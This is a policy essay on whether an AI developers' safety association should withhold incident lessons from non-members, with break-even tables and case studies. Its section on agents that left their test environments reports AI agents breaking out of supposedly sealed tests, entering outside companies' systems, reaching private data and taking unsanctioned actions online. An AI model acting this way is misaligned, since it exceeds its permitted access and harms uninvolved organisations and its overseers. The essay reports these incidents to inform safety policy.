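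Most of the harm from an accident may also fall on people other than the developer. Suppose an accident would do $6 billion of damage, and the developer would have to pay $1 billion of that. When the developer decides whether to join to get the lesson, it counts only that $1 billion. Withholding the lesson therefore puts fairly weak pressure on the developer to join, while leaving everyone else at risk of the other $5 billion in losses.

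Some of the organisations that need the lessons couldn't join, including companies that build tests for AI models, government institutes that run the tests and universities that study the results.

### The case for restriction

Companies may report less if they expect their reports to become public. The Frontier Model Forum argues that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors. A company with these fears may write a vague report or none at all, and then no other company learns from what happened.

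Some reports also contain information that people could use to cause harm. An accident report can describe the damage, advise others on what to check, and explain how to reproduce the accident. The explanation is usually the dangerous part, and an author can often leave it out. But sometimes attackers can work out where to look just from learning that a flaw exists.

Giving non-members free access to safety reports also removes a reason to join. If inspections prevent more accidents than reports do, an association that shares its reports freely may lose its best chance to inspect the companies it worries about most. Inspections can miss serious problems, though, as they did with the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse.

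### A break-even calculation

Suppose a developer gets an association's lessons free and stays outside. The association then stops sharing with it. With probability q, the developer joins, and membership averts 10 units of expected harm. Otherwise it stays out without the lessons, which adds 6 units. Withholding makes the world safer on average if:

10q > 6(1 − q)

This simplifies to 16q > 6, so q must exceed 0.375. On average, withholding averts 2 units of harm if q is 0.5 but adds 2.8 units if q is 0.2.

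These numbers are invented, but changing them one at a time shows which assumptions matter.

| Change to the example | Withholding pays if | Minimum q |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16q > 6 | 0.375 |
| Members face few checks, so joining averts only 2 units | 8q > 6 | 0.75 |
| Most of the lessons are public anyway, so going without adds only 2 | 12q > 2 | 0.17 |
| The developer had a 20 per cent chance of joining even with free lessons | 16q > 8 | 0.5 |
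| Open sharing would make members report less, adding 2 units | 16q > 4 | 0.25 |
| One other organisation, which cannot join, also loses the lessons and adds 6 | 16q > 12 | 0.75 |
| Two such organisations lose the lessons | 16q > 18 | Impossible |

The benefit of 10 units depends on what the association requires of its members. The Forum does not appear to inspect its members, so bringing in another developer might avert little harm, and withholding safety information would then be hard to justify. An association more like INPO, which does inspect its members, would have a better case for withholding it.

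The figure of 6 units depends on how capable the outsider's models are, how much its staff would work out on their own, and whether it would act on the lessons. A very careless company might ignore the lessons, in which case withholding them adds little harm. Sharing the lessons does the most good when a company is reasonably careful but hasn't thought of a particular problem.

The value of q is probably the hardest to estimate. INPO and WANO have no record of expelling an operator, so there is no direct evidence from the nuclear industry. A leading AI developer with a large safety team would probably have a low q, because it would lose less by staying out. The numbers are also connected, because a more important lesson gives the developer more reason to join but also makes missing it more dangerous.

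The last two rows are the most worrying for anyone who favours withholding. An association may want to keep a lesson from only one stubborn company, but a members-only rule keeps it from every non-member. The association could tell the other non-members in confidence, though each extra recipient makes it more likely that the stubborn company will hear it too.

### The agents that left their test environments

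The agent incidents of summer 2026 test these arguments fairly well. In July, OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

Anthropic responded by looking for similar failures in its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Within a day, Anthropic had found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, in incidents dating back to April. In the most serious, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. By the time Anthropic published its findings on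 30 July, it had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The review also missed something. While assembling transcripts in August for METR, the outside evaluator, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January.

This is good evidence for openness. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review, and without it the affected organisations might have remained unaware for much longer. The most useful lesson was that developers needed to check that test systems they believed to be sealed off really had no internet access, and attackers gain very little from knowing that.

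But OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, so a confidential warning might have prompted the same review. The stronger argument for telling everyone is that organisations outside the Forum run these tests too. Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments in Anthropic's first three incidents, is not a member. Neither is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose for that test. According to OpenAI, the institute also found that one of OpenAI's models had taken two unsanctioned actions in its tests.

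OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar capabilities soon. If OpenAI is right, a members-only warning would not reach a growing number of the people who could have the next accident.

The incidents also give some support to the case for confidentiality. Both companies have since faced inquiries from the European Commission, which could make the next company more reluctant to come forward. OpenAI would have found it hard to stay silent because Hugging Face had already gone public. Anthropic's disclosure looks more voluntary, since the affected organisations hadn't noticed the intrusions. A developer whose agent escaped but harmed nobody would have even less reason to publish, so confidentiality may matter most for near misses.

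Anthropic told the public about the consequences and the lessons, but it too held back details. It withheld most of the transcripts to protect the affected organisations, and planned to let METR, an outside reviewer, see them all.

Neither approach would have solved an earlier problem inside OpenAI, because an association can't pass on a warning that its member hasn't yet recognised. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how significant this was.

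### The leak about PHP

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed two critical flaws that could let an attacker take control of a web server. They used coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to prepare a fix. The maintainers may also warn companies that distribute the software. Everyone involved keeps the flaw secret under an embargo until an agreed date, when the fix and the details become public.

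PHP's developers had seen the first signs of one flaw in 2024 but couldn't agree on a fix. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls this a "structural failure". The problem became urgent on 11 August 2026, when OpenAI and the security firm Calif independently reported that attackers could exploit the flaw. Barnes's *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (2026) quotes a foundation board member as saying that close to 100 vendors eventually worked under the embargo.

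The secret held for ten weeks and then leaked on 20 October, two days before the planned release. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the flaws' identifiers began circulating online and that Calif mistakenly published a video of an attack working. A forum user who helped to break the embargo said they had not known about it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. The maintainers moved the release forward by a day rather than releasing the fix at once, because distributors were still packaging it and many users would have had no easy way to install it.

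The leak alarmed people without giving them the information they needed to protect themselves. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) explains that the most widely repeated workaround helped with only one of the two flaws. None of the accounts Daubois read mentioned the measure that the official advisory listed first for the other flaw. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

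It is hard to say how much damage the leak did. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attack attempts to 17 October, before the leak, and reports that mass activity began shortly after the fixes came out. On 30 October, *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) concluded that website owners had largely avoided a wave of mass hacks. Days later, *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) described the attacks as ravaging servers. The October fix was incomplete, so PHP's maintainers issued another in November, along with fixes for other critical flaws, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026).

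The episode supports keeping some information secret for a while. If OpenAI and Calif had published in August, attackers could have used the flaws for weeks before anyone had a fix. But it doesn't support keeping fixes from non-members, because every website needed them. The vendors got early notice because they could help protect other people, not because they had paid dues or accepted inspections.

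AI is making such secrets harder to keep. Dan Lorenc, the chief executive of the software security company Chainguard, says that on 16 October a researcher told his company that something was coming in PHP. That night Chainguard found the flaw using its own tools and an AI model with a basic prompt. If he is right, one vague sentence was enough to lead the company to it. Attackers have AI models too, so long embargoes are becoming riskier.

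Larger groups are also more likely to leak. Suppose each recipient has a 1 per cent chance of leaking a secret, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 6 per cent with six recipients and about 63 per cent with 100.

Chainguard then published fixed versions of PHP more than six hours before the agreed time. Lorenc said other vendors had confirmed attacks. Nils Adermann, the board member, replied that they had seen only unsuccessful attempts. The obvious penalty for breaking an embargo is exclusion from the next one, but Chainguard's users might then have to wait longer for fixes. The association would face the same dilemma on a larger scale if it withheld safety information from non-members.

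### Early access for some and publication for all

An association of AI developers could copy this timetable by giving members a warning immediately and publishing it a month later. If the delay added only 0.5 units of harm in the break-even example, withholding the warning for that month would reduce expected harm overall whenever q exceeded about 0.05. The developer would have less reason to join, since it would get the warning eventually, but withholding would need only a small chance of persuading it.

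Security companies already sell this kind of head start. In July 2026 Searchlight Cyber found a flaw in WordPress, software used to build websites, and warned its customers two days before publishing an advisory. It published as soon as WordPress released a fix. Even then, millions of sites remained vulnerable, so making information public doesn't ensure that people act on it.

Delaying the release of safety information makes sense only if it gives someone time to reduce the danger. A delay suits a software flaw, because the maintainers can use the time to write a fix, but not a general lesson about test environments. If Anthropic had been outside the Forum and had heard about OpenAI's incident 30 days later, its review would have started on about 22 August instead of 23 July, and its tests might have continued in the meantime.

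Other information never becomes safe to publish. Publishing a jailbreak for an open model will still help criminals after the developer has fixed its own version, if the jailbreak works on copies people have already downloaded. Instructions for making a biological weapon remain dangerous however long the association waits to publish them.

### Which benefits an association could withhold

The benefits fall into three groups, depending on what happens to other people when someone goes without them.

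| Who should get it | Benefits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Members only | Loaned staff, benchmarking and legal protection | Outsiders lose something useful, but usually without much added danger to the public |
| Everyone | Urgent warnings, fixes and general lessons from incidents | One organisation's ignorance can harm many others |
| Vetted recipients, whether or not they are members | Working jailbreaks, details of unfixed flaws, sensitive test results and signs of copying | Some outsiders need them, but publication would help attackers |

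An association that withholds help and information from non-members should make exceptions. It might reasonably refuse to lend a non-member an engineer for six months, but it should send help if that company has lost control of a model. A developer that doesn't know it is behind on safety may also be more dangerous, so the association could publish industry averages and keep detailed comparisons for members.

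Vetting should check whether a recipient can keep the information secret and use it to protect people. Members could be tempted to reject a competitor, so a government institute or an independent evaluator might be a better judge. Recipients could agree to the Forum's existing limits on how members use shared information. A recipient that leaked a jailbreak would no longer be sent jailbreaks, but it would still get urgent warnings.

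The Forum's planned trial of sharing with non-members could show whether this works. If it does, the Forum will have to attract new members with other benefits, and so far it has few.
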